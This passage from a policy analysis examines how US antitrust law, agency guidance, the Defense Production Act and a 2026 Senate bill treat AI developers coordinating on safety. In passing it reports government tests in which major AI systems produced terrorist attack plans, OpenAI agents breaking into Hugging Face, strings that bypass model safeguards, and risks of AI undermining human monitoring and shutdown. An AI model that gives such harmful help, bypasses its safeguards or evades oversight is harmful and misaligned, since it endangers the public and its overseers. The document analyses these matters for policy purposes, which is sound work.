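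Lawmakers can also have companies' products tested without the companies' cooperation. At the request of Democratic Senator Maggie Hassan, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four produced plans for terrorist attacks, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). The investigators said the details were not new, but the systems had done weeks or months of work in hours. The office ran these tests in the spring, before the companies signed the accord, so the results do not show whether the accord has worked. It could repeat the tests to find out whether safeguards have improved.

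Hassan will lead the Senate Homeland Security Committee in the new Congress and plans to devote one of her first hearings to AI risks. Lawmakers can use hearings to test a company's account by comparing witnesses. Jensen Huang's testimony about smuggled Nvidia chips on 3 December conflicted with what Nvidia's top lawyer had testified the day before, according to WSVN's *Jensen Huang faces bruising questions over affairs, chip smuggling*. Lawmakers could similarly ask AI executives what they had told one another about slowing down, and the subscribers suing the four companies could use any public answers as evidence.

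## Guidance and advance review from the antitrust agencies

Under the White House accord, the companies will meet regularly to develop standards, but they must work out for themselves what antitrust law lets them agree to at those meetings. The Justice Department and the FTC could help without a new law by publishing general guidelines, issuing a policy statement on one subject, or reviewing a particular plan before the companies carry it out. In each case, the agencies would only be stating what they themselves intend to do, because neither can create an antitrust exemption. Companies can also get limited protection in court by registering a joint research venture under an existing statute.

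### The guidelines on competitor collaborations

In April 2000 the two agencies published guidelines on how they judged joint projects between rivals, including two "safety zones" for projects they would not normally challenge. One covered projects whose members together held no more than 20 per cent of the market. The other covered joint research when at least three independent competitors had the means and the incentive to do similar research. Neither zone covered agreements that are illegal per se.

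These zones would have given the leading AI developers little protection. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together would probably hold more than 20 per cent of any market for frontier models, and they could have used the research zone only if three other developers were in a position to do comparable work. Falling outside the zones did not make a project unlawful, but its members had to rely on the guidelines' general analysis.

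The agencies withdrew the guidelines on 11 December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. They said the guidelines did not account for technologies such as AI and risked "creating safe harbors that have no basis in antitrust statutes", according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024). They offered no replacement and told companies to consult the statutes and case law. Baker McKenzie's *DOJ and FTC Withdraw Competitor Collaboration Guidance* reports that the FTC's two Republican commissioners dissented and criticised the timing. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the commission, later said the decision "left millions of businesses in the dark", according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

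On 23 February 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidelines and took comments until May. They were still revising the guidelines on 1 July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Legal commentary through November mentions no replacement.

### Proposals for an AI safe harbour

In June 2023, Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, quoted that request in urging the agencies to create a safe harbour for work on AI safety and security. It wanted the safe harbour to cover attacks on models and faults such as false answers and gradual changes in a model's behaviour. It also suggested that the agencies consult the government's cybersecurity and technical standards bodies, which know more about such faults than competition lawyers do.

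Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, asked the agencies in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (2026) to state that they ordinarily will not challenge several kinds of AI collaboration, including research before a product reaches the market and standards that serve objective technical and safety goals. For example, rivals could agree on how to attack one another's models in tests, or on common categories for reporting incidents. An independent administrator could collect the data and remove company names to limit what rivals learned about one another.

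Abbott's main argument is that if uncertain law deters companies from a useful project, the public may never learn what it lost. He thinks this is especially harmful in research, where much of the benefit goes to people other than the companies paying for it. The argument is strongest for projects that produce something, such as a better test. It does not easily extend to agreements to produce less, and Abbott's safe harbours exclude "naked agreements on price, output, wages, or customer allocation". The Competitive Enterprise Institute quotes that exclusion with approval, so a coordinated slowdown would get no protection even under two of the submissions most favourable to cooperation.

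The International Center for Law and Economics, another group sceptical of regulation, recommended a safe harbour for research collaborations with a market share below 25 per cent, according to aicentral. Two small developers with 10 per cent each would qualify, but a project that included the leading companies almost certainly would not. Such a threshold reduces the risk that incumbents will use safety work to protect themselves, but it also leaves out the companies whose models are the most dangerous. Abbott is wary of market shares because they change too quickly in a new industry to show much about future competition.

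### The 2014 statement on cybersecurity

The agencies' 2014 policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information is the closest thing to existing guidance on AI safety, and the agencies kept it when they withdrew the general guidelines. In the statement, they concluded that "properly designed cyber threat information sharing is not likely to raise antitrust concerns" (quoted in Braverman, 2014, *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*).

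The agencies' two main reasons were that sharing such information makes computer networks more secure and that the information is technical and limited in scope. They contrasted it with current or future prices, output and business plans, according to the Benton Institute's *Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission Issue Antitrust Policy Statement*. They also warned companies not to use the exchange as a cover for limiting competition.

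The statement drew on the Justice Department's review in 2000 of a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute, whose members wanted to exchange information about threats to the energy industry. The department had no objection as long as they discussed only security, and not prices, purchasing or future product innovation. AI developers would find it hard to avoid discussing future products, because the danger often lies in what those products can do.

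Suppose developer A finds a string of text that makes several companies' models ignore their safeguards. A can send it to developers B and C, and each can decide for itself how to respond. If A adds that it will hold back its next model until June, B and C learn when they will face a new competing model. If all three agree to wait until June, they have agreed on output, and the reasons for tolerating the exchange of technical data no longer apply. The table extends the agencies' reasoning to all five forms of coordination.

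| Form of coordination | Does the reasoning of the 2014 statement apply? |
|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Yes, if the companies share technical details and not their plans |
| Joint testing | Partly. It supports exchanging the faults that testers find, but not revealing a rival's unreleased products |
| Common safety standards | Only to the technical information behind a standard, not to a promise to follow it |
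| Shared conditions for release | No, because the companies would agree on when they may sell |
| Coordinated slowdown | No, because the companies would agree on how much to develop, or how fast |

Even for threat information, the statement has gaps. The agencies wrote it with items such as internet addresses and malware signatures in mind. The Competitive Enterprise Institute argues that it does not adequately cover ways to bypass a model's safeguards or poison its training data. The agencies could probably fill those gaps easily, since both threats resemble ordinary software vulnerabilities. Misbehaviour without an outside attacker would be harder to cover. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a useful warning to rivals might have had to describe what an unreleased model could do, which is also commercially valuable information.

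Some companies have worked together without waiting for clearer guidance. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Antitrust Division, would not comment on that work but said his staff monitored collaboration in AI. He was open to "creative solutions" as long as the division could still pursue unlawful agreements.

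### Woodward's offer and the update under consideration

Assefi left at the end of June, and Stanley Woodward, the department's third-ranking official, took over the division temporarily. On 17 September, five days after Amodei asked for a waiver, Woodward said that the administration was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance to address threats from AI. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that, according to Woodward, no frontier laboratory had yet accepted his offer to meet.

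Koenig reported in October that the companies had sought a broad exemption, but this does not show that any of them later accepted the offer. An exemption would give them much more than an updated statement could. An update of the guidance Woodward mentioned would naturally cover threats and defences, and the companies can already share much of that information.

No updated statement had appeared by 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of antitrust experts. Most of them opposed an exemption but wanted guidance or quick answers to companies' questions. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not say which expert gave which answer, so the panel is useful evidence of the arguments but weaker evidence of how many lawyers share them.

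One obstacle to an update is that both agencies issued the 2014 statement, and the FTC's chairman has been more hostile to the companies than Woodward has. Another is that Woodward may not be the official who decides whether to issue an update or who answers a company's request for advice. In July, Trump nominated Adam Candeub to lead the Antitrust Division, and Skadden reported on 24 November that the full Senate had yet to vote.

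### Business review letters and advisory opinions

A company or trade association can ask the Justice Department's Antitrust Division for a business review letter about its own plan. The department's regulation requires applicants to disclose everything relevant, including the documents that would put the plan into effect and details of any oral understandings. The department can answer that it does not currently intend to sue, decline to give that assurance, or refuse to consider the request. It reviews only proposed conduct, so developers could not get a letter about a joint slowdown they had already begun.

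The department publishes the request and its answer, although applicants can ask it to keep commercially sensitive material confidential. Publication helps protect customers and smaller rivals by letting them see what the leading companies want to do together. It also gives companies a reason to hesitate, because the subscribers suing over the alleged slowdown could quote an unfavourable answer.

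The review can take months. IEEE, an engineering association that sets technical standards, asked about a new patent policy in September 2014 and received its letter in February 2015. Amodei worried about dangers 6 to 12 months away, so a review that long would use up much of the time he hoped to gain. One member of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel asked for "prompt (!)" responses.

The agencies have moved faster in an emergency. In March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, they promised to answer requests related to public health within seven days of receiving the necessary information. On 4 April the department cleared a plan by five medical suppliers to work with the government to get masks and other equipment to hospitals. The plan was easier to approve than one to hold products back because it was meant to increase supply.

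The FTC offers advisory opinions, which can come from the commissioners if a question is new or of significant public interest, and from staff otherwise. Under the FTC's rules, the commission can withdraw its opinion but will not take action against a company for relying on it in good faith, provided the company disclosed all the relevant facts and stops promptly when told to. A staff opinion gives less protection. A business review letter states only the Justice Department's present intention, and the department can still sue later. But according to its regulation, the department has never brought criminal charges after giving a favourable answer to applicants who disclosed their plans fully and truthfully.

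A contract for joint testing would suit either procedure. The developers could submit the rules on who sees an unreleased model, what the testers report, and how release dates stay confidential. A request to approve a slowdown would be much harder for officials to answer, because they would have to decide whether safety justified less competition. One of the Chamber's experts doubted that the agencies had the authority or expertise to do this, and the Supreme Court's ruling against the engineers supports that doubt. The agencies are also less likely to give a favourable answer because they argued in their coal case filing that a social goal does not excuse an output restriction.

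Felstead considers the review procedure more burdensome than general guidance but suggests that the Justice Department could invite requests for review. This would help most with testing and incident reports, where companies may be avoiding lawful work because they fear an investigation.

### Registering a joint research venture

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects companies in court, which the agencies' guidance does not. Congress passed the original act for research ventures in 1984 and later extended it to joint production and standards bodies. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, including in cases under similar state laws. If the members have notified the agencies, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages, not treble damages. Members must send the notice within 90 days of signing their agreement, identifying themselves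 and describing the venture's nature and objectives. The agencies publish a notice of the venture but do not approve the venture itself.

In the earlier example of subscribers who lost $120 million, this would reduce the companies' liability from $360 million to $120 million, plus interest and legal costs. The lower figure would apply only if the conduct fell within both the act and the notice.

Suppose three developers fund a laboratory that studies how models deceive their testers. Felstead thinks well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify under the act, because it covers theoretical analysis, experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output. It also excludes most limits on members' research outside the venture, unless the limits are needed to prevent misuse of the venture's confidential information. The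 developers therefore could not protect a cap on their own training runs by writing it into the laboratory's contract.

The act's help with common safety standards is also limited. It protects a qualifying standards body, but not the companies that take part in its work. If Anthropic and OpenAI used a standards body to exclude a smaller rival, the body might owe only actual damages while the two companies still faced treble damages.

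Felstead proposes that Congress amend the act to allow output restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, under a public process with time limits and review. For example, a newly discovered dangerous capability might justify a short pause. The agencies could not create this new antitrust protection by interpreting the current act more generously.

### Enforcers and plaintiffs whom guidance does not bind

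If the Justice Department tells four developers that it does not intend to challenge their common monitoring standard, a customer can still sue them. The department's letter might help their defence since, according to Mondaq, courts can treat agency guidance as persuasive. But the judge would apply the Sherman Act and could disagree with the department.

State attorneys general can disagree too, as they did over the Paramount merger, and they sometimes win. The Justice Department settled its monopoly case against Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster, in 2026, but a group of states continued the case. In April a federal jury found that the company had broken the law, according to Semafor.

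A later administration can also withdraw or revise guidance. The agencies withdrew older safe harbours for information sharing in 2023, a year before they withdrew the collaboration guidelines, as ArentFox Schiff notes. Letters to individual applicants can be revised too. In 2020, under a different administration, the Justice Department sent IEEE a supplement that criticised parts of the department's 2015 analysis and urged the association to reconsider its policy.

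Prosecutors generally have five years to bring criminal antitrust charges. If developers made an illegal agreement in December 2026 and ended it the same month, prosecutors could charge them until December 2031, almost three years into the next presidential term. Full disclosure in a business review would make charges unlikely, but it would not prevent a civil suit.

One of the Chamber's experts preferred guidance to an exemption because agencies can amend or withdraw guidance when technology changes. That flexibility helps when developers exchange warnings about attacks, since they can stop if the rules change. It is less useful for a slowdown, because a developer that has delayed a model for six months cannot recover the lost time and may still be liable for the agreement after the guidance is withdrawn.

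## Laws that let rivals coordinate under official supervision

Agency guidance does not bind customers or state attorneys general, but Congress can pass a law that gives companies a defence against their lawsuits too. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act does this for rivals who work together on a national defence problem, if the government starts the project, runs the meetings and approves the result. The FTC's example is an agreement to make ships available to the military in an emergency. President Truman signed the act in 1950 amid supply concerns during the Korean War, according to the Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026).

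The Trump administration has used Section 708 of the Defense Production Act twice since 2025, for nuclear fuel and for munitions, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for the munitions project, said it would let suppliers work together and "essentially collude" (Roque 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*). Both projects are meant to increase supply, whereas an AI slowdown would reduce it.

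### How a voluntary agreement takes effect

The act calls these arrangements "voluntary agreements" because no company has to join, but companies cannot start one themselves. The steps below come from the statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, and from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Voluntary Agreements Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950* (1981).

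1. The President finds that conditions exist that "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". He can delegate his role to an official whom the Senate has confirmed. The rules call the official in charge the sponsor.
2. The sponsor sends the Attorney General and FEMA a proposal that sets out the agreement's purpose, the facts behind the finding and the companies that would take part. The sponsor must consult the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before consulting industry, and needs the Attorney General's approval to go ahead.
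3. The sponsor chairs the meetings at which the companies develop the agreement. The Attorney General and the FTC's chairman, or their delegates, must attend. The sponsor announces each meeting at least seven days ahead in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Any interested person may attend, unless the sponsor closes the meeting to protect matters such as military or trade secrets.
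4. The sponsor has a verbatim transcript made and sends it to both antitrust agencies. The public can read the transcript and the agreement, apart from protected material.
5. The sponsor certifies that the agreement is necessary, and Congress receives a copy.
6. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chairman, finds in writing that neither a less anticompetitive agreement nor having no agreement could reasonably achieve the purpose. The Federal Register publishes this finding, and only then can the agreement take effect.

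The FTC must be in the room and can advise against an agreement, but only the Attorney General can block it.

Officials stay involved after approval. A federal employee must attend every meeting that participants hold to carry out the agreement, and participants must keep their records, including messages to one another about the agreement, for five years. The two antitrust agencies monitor what the companies do. The sponsor or the Attorney General can end or change the agreement at any time, and it expires after five years unless officials make the same findings again.

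### What a participant gains

Section 708 gives a participant a defence in civil and criminal cases under federal antitrust law and similar state laws, but it does not prevent anyone from suing. The participant must prove that it followed the statute, the rules and the terms of the agreement, and that the government authorised and actively supervised the agreement. The supervision requirement is similar to the one the Supreme Court applied to California's wine scheme. The defence fails if the other side shows that the participant acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law. The defence is easier to use than it was before 1991, when the participant had to prove its own good faith.

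The defence also covers the official meetings at which companies develop an agreement, which a plaintiff could otherwise use as evidence of collusion. It does not cover private talks before the government begins the process. Mondaq advises companies not to rely on Section 708 to coordinate until officials have approved an agreement that includes them.

The protection is also more durable than guidance. If a new administration ends an agreement, participants lose the defence only for what they do afterwards. A developer that had already delayed a model for six months could still defend that delay in court.

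Unlike the research venture act, section 708 does not expressly exclude agreements to restrict output. Until 2009 it referred to expanding production and supply "beyond levels needed to meet essential civilian demand", a phrase Congress then replaced with "national defense". The section's title and FEMA's rules still mention expansion, which would help a plaintiff argue that Congress never meant to protect an agreement to produce less. The developers would have the stronger argument, because courts give a statute's text more weight than its title or an agency's older rule. However, there are no published decisions on the defence, so the question remains unsettled.

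### FEMA's agreement on medical supplies

The best-known recent use of Section 708 came during the Covid-19 pandemic. On 27 March 2020 President Trump delegated his authority over voluntary agreements for the pandemic to the Secretary of Health and Human Services and the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department includes FEMA. FEMA held a public web conference in May to develop an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies. The agreement took effect on 17 August.

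FEMA invited companies and other organisations with relevant resources or expertise to join, and chaired the committee through which they worked. The agreement was a general framework, and participants did the detailed work under "plans of action", the act's term for documented methods of carrying out an agreement. The first plan, in December 2020, covered the manufacture, allocation and distribution of protective equipment such as masks and gowns. Five more followed in 2021, for goods including test kits, drugs and medical gases.

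This kind of coordination can involve information that rivals would normally keep from each other. Suppose one manufacturer can make two million masks a month and another has unsold stock in a region with few cases. FEMA must know both facts to direct supplies to the hospitals that need them most, but the companies could use the same facts to keep prices high. FEMA's agreement therefore restricted how competitors could share commercially sensitive information, and officials attended their meetings.

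The Attorney General reviewed the agreement before it took effect and had to find that no less restrictive alternative would work. That finding was about whether the agreement was necessary, so it is not evidence that the agreement later got more masks to hospitals. The test may also have been less demanding than it sounds. According to Mondaq, no Attorney General is known to have rejected a proposed agreement, probably because the sponsor and the antitrust agencies work out its structure together first.

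The procedure was slow for an emergency. The agreement came almost five months after the President's delegation, and the first plan more than eight months after it. The Justice Department had cleared the five medical suppliers' joint plan in early April, before FEMA held its first meeting on the agreement. The munitions project has not been fast either. In June 2026 Cadenazzi said he had been working on it since around September, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*, and the President had only just made the finding that begins the process.

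### The pandemic preparedness act

Congress wrote a narrower exemption in Section 405 of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006. It allows the Secretary of Health and Human Services to bring together companies that develop vaccines, drugs and other products against epidemics or biological attacks. Companies may want to divide the research or share a factory because a product needed only in a disaster may have few buyers until one happens.

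Taking part in an official meeting does not violate antitrust law. If the companies then write an agreement, they need a separate exemption to carry it out. The Attorney General consults the FTC's chairman and normally has 15 business days to decide whether to grant the exemption. If the agreement would substantially harm competition, the Attorney General can approve it only if that harm is reasonably necessary to make the product available. The exemption lasts up to three years, and officials can renew it.

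| | Section 708, Defense Production Act | Section 405, pandemic preparedness act |
|---|---|---|
| Who convenes | The President or a Senate-confirmed delegate | The Secretary of Health and Human Services |
| Who is present | The sponsor and both antitrust agencies while companies develop the agreement, and a federal employee at later meetings | The Secretary's department as chair. The Attorney General, the FTC's chairman and the Secretary of Homeland Security may attend |
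| What companies may agree | Action that helps provide for the national defence | Development, manufacture, distribution, purchase or storage of medical products against epidemics and biological attacks |
| What stays forbidden | Anything outside the approved agreement, or done in order to violate antitrust law | Exchanging cost or profit data that the project does not need, and dividing markets without express approval |
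| What record exists | Verbatim transcripts of the meetings that develop the agreement, and participants' records for five years | Verbatim transcripts, which officials can keep from the public |

Section 405 could not protect a slowdown of AI development. It might cover an AI company that helped design a vaccine, but a language model is not a medical product, even if its developer delays it to prevent a biological attack. Congress also made the section temporary, and a 2019 extension ran only until December 2023. The section's deadline for the Attorney General would be worth copying in a law on AI, since developers would want an answer while a dangerous model was still unreleased.

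### Applying Section 708 to a rule on cyber tests

Suppose four AI developers want a joint rule on models that could be used for hacking. Under the rule, each developer gives a new model to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation before releasing it, and the Center tests whether the model can break into a simulated electricity company without human help. If it can, the model fails, and its developer holds it back until it passes, for up to 90 days. A rival whose model has passed can release it immediately.

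The rule could probably meet the national defence requirement. The act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) also provides evidence of a threat. It describes a test in which Anthropic's Mythos model could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people 20 hours. A general slowdown to allow more time for safety research would be harder to justify, because the President would have to connect it to a direct threat to national defence.

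Ball and Frazier doubt that the act suits the oversight of frontier AI. They describe the part that contains Section 708 as a "potpourri" of provisions that help administer the act. But they mainly object to a plan to force companies to submit their models for review. They acknowledge that the act allows voluntary arrangements that antitrust law might otherwise prohibit, so their objection is weaker against Section 708.

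Under Trump, the plan would probably stop at the President's decision. On the day he signed the White House accord, he said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" by the companies (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A President who thinks self-policing works has little reason to find a threat that requires an official agreement. A 2012 executive order delegates the power to begin talks under Section 708 to the heads of several agencies, but a cabinet member is unlikely to use it against the President's wishes. The Noerr rule protects the companies if they ask for an agreement, but they cannot make the government start the process.

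**The Attorney General's finding.** Even under a more willing President, the developers would still have to explain why less restrictive measures would not be enough. For example, each developer could decide on its own to withhold a model that failed. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos, which it gave only to selected organisations so that they could take precautions. Developers could also warn the owners of vulnerable systems before a release, and the voluntary federal review already gives officials up to 30 days with a new model.

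The developers' best answer is that companies may skip these measures for fear of losing customers, and that warnings help only if system owners can make repairs in time. But the Attorney General might want evidence that companies had skipped reviews or released dangerous models under competitive pressure. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Antitrust Division, has suggested that existing law leaves enough room for cooperation on safety, according to Mondaq. Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under President Biden, said AI companies do not need to coordinate to make their products safe. The Attorney General could disagree with both, but would have to explain why in a published finding.

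The rule's design would make it easier to defend, because it delays only models that fail the cyber test and sets a time limit. Alaga and Schuett's scheme would be harder to defend, since it also stops rivals from developing similar models. A cap on the computing power of every training run would be harder still, because the Attorney General could point to the cyber test as a less restrictive way to protect the power grid.

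**Meetings and supervision.** If the rule passed these tests, the rest of the procedure would be demanding but workable. The sponsor could close discussions of classified tests or trade secrets to the public while officials kept a full transcript. Participants would have to be "reasonably representative" of the industry, so the four largest developers might have to admit smaller ones. Including smaller developers would make it somewhat harder for the largest to write a test that only they could afford to pass.

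Suppose developer A's model fails in March and A releases it in May, after fixing the problem. A customer who sues over the delay should lose if A can prove that it followed the agreement. If developer B's model passes in March but B privately promises A to wait until May, neither developer has a defence for that promise. The agreement lets B release its model, so the promise falls outside the agreement's terms.

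**Leaving the agreement.** FEMA's rules let any participant leave by written notice, and they override any conflicting term in an agreement. A developer whose model was about to fail could therefore leave and release it. The agreement could hardly impose a large penalty for leaving, and an earlier example showed that a promise to slow down may not hold without one. But officials would learn of the departure at once from the notice, and the other developers would soon learn of it too. They could then leave as well, so a developer that expected to need their cooperation again might stay. Section 708 would remove most of the legal risk of the joint rule, but it would give companies only a modest extra reason to follow the rule.

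If an event such as an attack damages critical infrastructure, the President can personally determine that a particular agreement is necessary to meet the resulting defence needs. The sponsor can then skip the ten-day consultation with the antitrust agencies. The sponsor would still need the Attorney General's approval, and developers could not use this route to delay a model before it caused any damage.

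### Proposals for AI and the act's present status

Neither of the Trump administration's two uses of Section 708 covers coordination among AI developers. Amodei asked for government mediation that would be close to the Section 708 procedure, but he did not propose using the act. Felstead's March 2026 survey of legal remedies leaves out Section 708, which is surprising because it is one of the few existing laws that could protect an output restriction.

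Other discussions of the act and AI concern the government's power over AI companies. LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* lists the act among the most promising existing powers for overseeing AI. In 2023 President Biden used the act to require developers to share safety test results, under an order that Trump later repealed. The Associated Press reported that in February 2026 Pentagon officials warned Anthropic that they might invoke the act to use its technology more widely without its consent. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, said the government had never used the act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe. After the Pentagon's warning, Anthropic might hesitate to ask the same administration to supervise a slowdown under the act.

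Most of the act's powers are due to expire on 30 September 2026. A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend them by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. Section 708 is one of four provisions exempt from the expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). It remained law when most of the act lapsed in October and November 2025. Another lapse could still complicate a new agreement on AI, because the act's definition of national defence would expire. Developers would then have less support for claiming that a test to protect the power grid serves national defence.

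## The 2026 attempt to exempt AI companies from antitrust law

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, introduced on 23 July 2026, would create an antitrust exemption for AI companies that share information about AI security risks or jointly delay AI models. Under Section 708, rivals can coordinate only after officials have started the process, chaired the talks and approved the result. The bill would let AI companies begin without any of those steps. Senators Adam Schiff (Democrat) and Jim Banks (Republican) are its lead sponsors, and Representatives Bob Latta (Republican) and George Whitesides (Democrat) lead the companion bill in the House.

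The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defence against China. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) describes it as a way for companies to work together against Chinese espionage. The main concern was distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers to gain similar abilities at a fraction of the cost. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's one-page summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), says Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. But the bill covers much more than distillation, and the summary's list of what companies may do omits joint delays.

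### What the companies could do

The exemption applies to "covered" AI security risks, which the bill defines as the potential for AI to do any of the following:

1. be stolen, distilled, weaponised or developed by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that significantly threatens national security;
2. substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
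3. disrupt critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or on public health or safety;
4. substantially weaken the ability of the people responsible for an AI system to monitor, control or shut it down;
5. improve itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms;
6. be open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

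Because the definition requires only a "potential" for harm, companies would not have to show that a disaster was likely or close. Anthropic's June essay was about self-improving AI, and Amodei's September essay was largely about losing control of AI agents. Both dangers are on the list, so companies could cite them to justify a general slowdown. The list leaves out job losses, false answers and harm to children, so companies could not use those as grounds.

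The bill would protect companies that exchange information and assistance to find, test for, investigate or reduce a covered risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff. A company that receives help would have to use it for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. For instance, if developer A warned developer B about a fault in an unreleased model, B's security team should not pass the details to its sales staff.

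Companies could also agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing, release or use of AI. Before they began, they would have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the scope of the restriction.

In both cases, reducing the risk would have to be the companies' "exclusive purpose", though the bill's definition would allow an "insubstantial part" of the action to serve other purposes. A company sued by a customer would have to prove that it had probably acted in good faith and for the required purpose. Suppose a safety team asks for a 90-day delay to finish its tests, and a finance director writes in an email that the delay will bring in another quarter's income from the old model. A court would have to decide how much that income mattered to the company. A company that lost could owe treble damages.

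The summary lists price fixing, market division, boycotts and monopolisation among the things that would stay illegal. But the bill's clause ruling them out refers only to sharing information and assistance, not to joint delays and limits. Price fixing would still be illegal because it would not delay or limit AI, but the status of boycotts is less clear. For example, three large developers might agree to withhold their best models from a start-up because its security is poor. That would limit the use of AI, so the exemption could apply if they proved they had acted for security. Congress could close this gap by applying the clause to both kinds of conduct.

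### Notice without approval

The Justice Department would receive the companies' notice but would not have to approve their plan. The bill sets no waiting period, so a slowdown could start on the day the notice arrived. It does not require that an official attend the companies' meetings or that the FTC be notified, and it does not limit how long a delay can last. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) suggests that companies could coordinate through government bodies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation or through the Frontier Model Forum, but the bill does not require either.

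The department would also have to keep the notice secret. Customers might learn of a delay only when a model they expected was not released. Under Section 708, by contrast, most of the record is public.

To stop an agreement, the Attorney General would have to ask a court for an injunction. The exemption would protect the companies only if they proved their good faith and purpose. Even then, the Attorney General could win by showing that the agreement was reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall. An administration opposed to a slowdown could argue that it would let Chinese developers catch up, since the bill's list of risks includes dangerous AI developed by China. This power is a safeguard, but the Attorney General could use it only after the companies had agreed, and would bear the burden of proving the increase in risk.

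The bill uses the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015's definition of antitrust law, which includes state antitrust laws that are consistent with federal law. The exemption would therefore also help companies defend against suits by state attorneys general, although courts would have to decide how it applied to stricter state laws. It would be unlikely to help the four companies that subscribers sued in September over an alleged slowdown agreement, because the bill requires notice before a joint delay begins and nothing in it applies the exemption to earlier conduct.

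### Comparison with the 2015 cybersecurity act

Schiff's office says the bill "tracks" the 2015 act. As Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* explains, that act lets private companies share certain cybersecurity information and help one another for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law. Companies remained uncertain about the law after the agencies published their 2014 statement, so Congress passed the act 20 months later.

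| | 2015 cybersecurity act | 2026 AI bill |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Threats to computer systems and the information on them | Six kinds of AI security risk |
| Sharing information and assistance | Yes | Yes |
| Agreements to delay or limit products | No | Yes, after notice to the Justice Department |
| Exchanges expressly left unprotected | Prices, costs, customer lists and future competitive plans | Prices and costs |
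| Protection beyond antitrust law | Yes, including some protection from liability for monitoring and sharing | Only secrecy for the companies' notices to the Justice Department |
| Expiry | 11 December 2026, unless Congress extends it | None |

The bill's list of unprotected exchanges omits customer lists and competitive plans. The omission has a practical reason, since companies fighting distillation need to compare suspicious accounts, and a warning about an unreleased model reveals part of its developer's plans. But rivals could use the same information to divide customers or time their releases.

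The 2015 act does not clearly cover distillation. Someone can copy a model by asking it millions of questions without breaking into a computer system, and the act excludes conduct that only violates a consumer service's terms. This is a good reason to extend the act's protection to warnings about distillation. The act is a much weaker precedent for joint delays, because it has never allowed companies to agree on when to release their products.

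The 2015 act was still in force in early December 2026 but was due to expire on the 11th. It first expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for short periods. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) describes two brief lapses, one during the autumn 2025 government shutdown and one early in 2026. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, has held up a longer renewal because he wants it to address free speech. Congress made the February renewal retroactive, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), but a company deciding whether to share a warning during a lapse could not have known it would.

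The AI bill has no expiry date, so it would avoid this problem. Permanent protection suits exchanges of warnings, which companies need to plan for and which do little harm to competition. It is harder to justify for joint slowdowns, because the leading companies and the main dangers may change within a few years. Congress could make the protection for exchanging warnings permanent and set an end date for the protection for joint slowdowns.

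### Three tests of the bill's wording

In the first test, developer A finds a group of accounts that seem to be distilling its model, and sends developers B and C the accounts' network addresses and a description of their behaviour. If the evidence points to a Chinese laboratory whose copying threatens national security, the bill would protect the warning. Each company could then block the accounts on its own. If all three agreed to block them, a plaintiff might call the agreement a boycott, which the bill's protection for information sharing does not cover. The companies could instead describe the agreement as a limit on the use of AI, but they would have to notify the Justice Department first.

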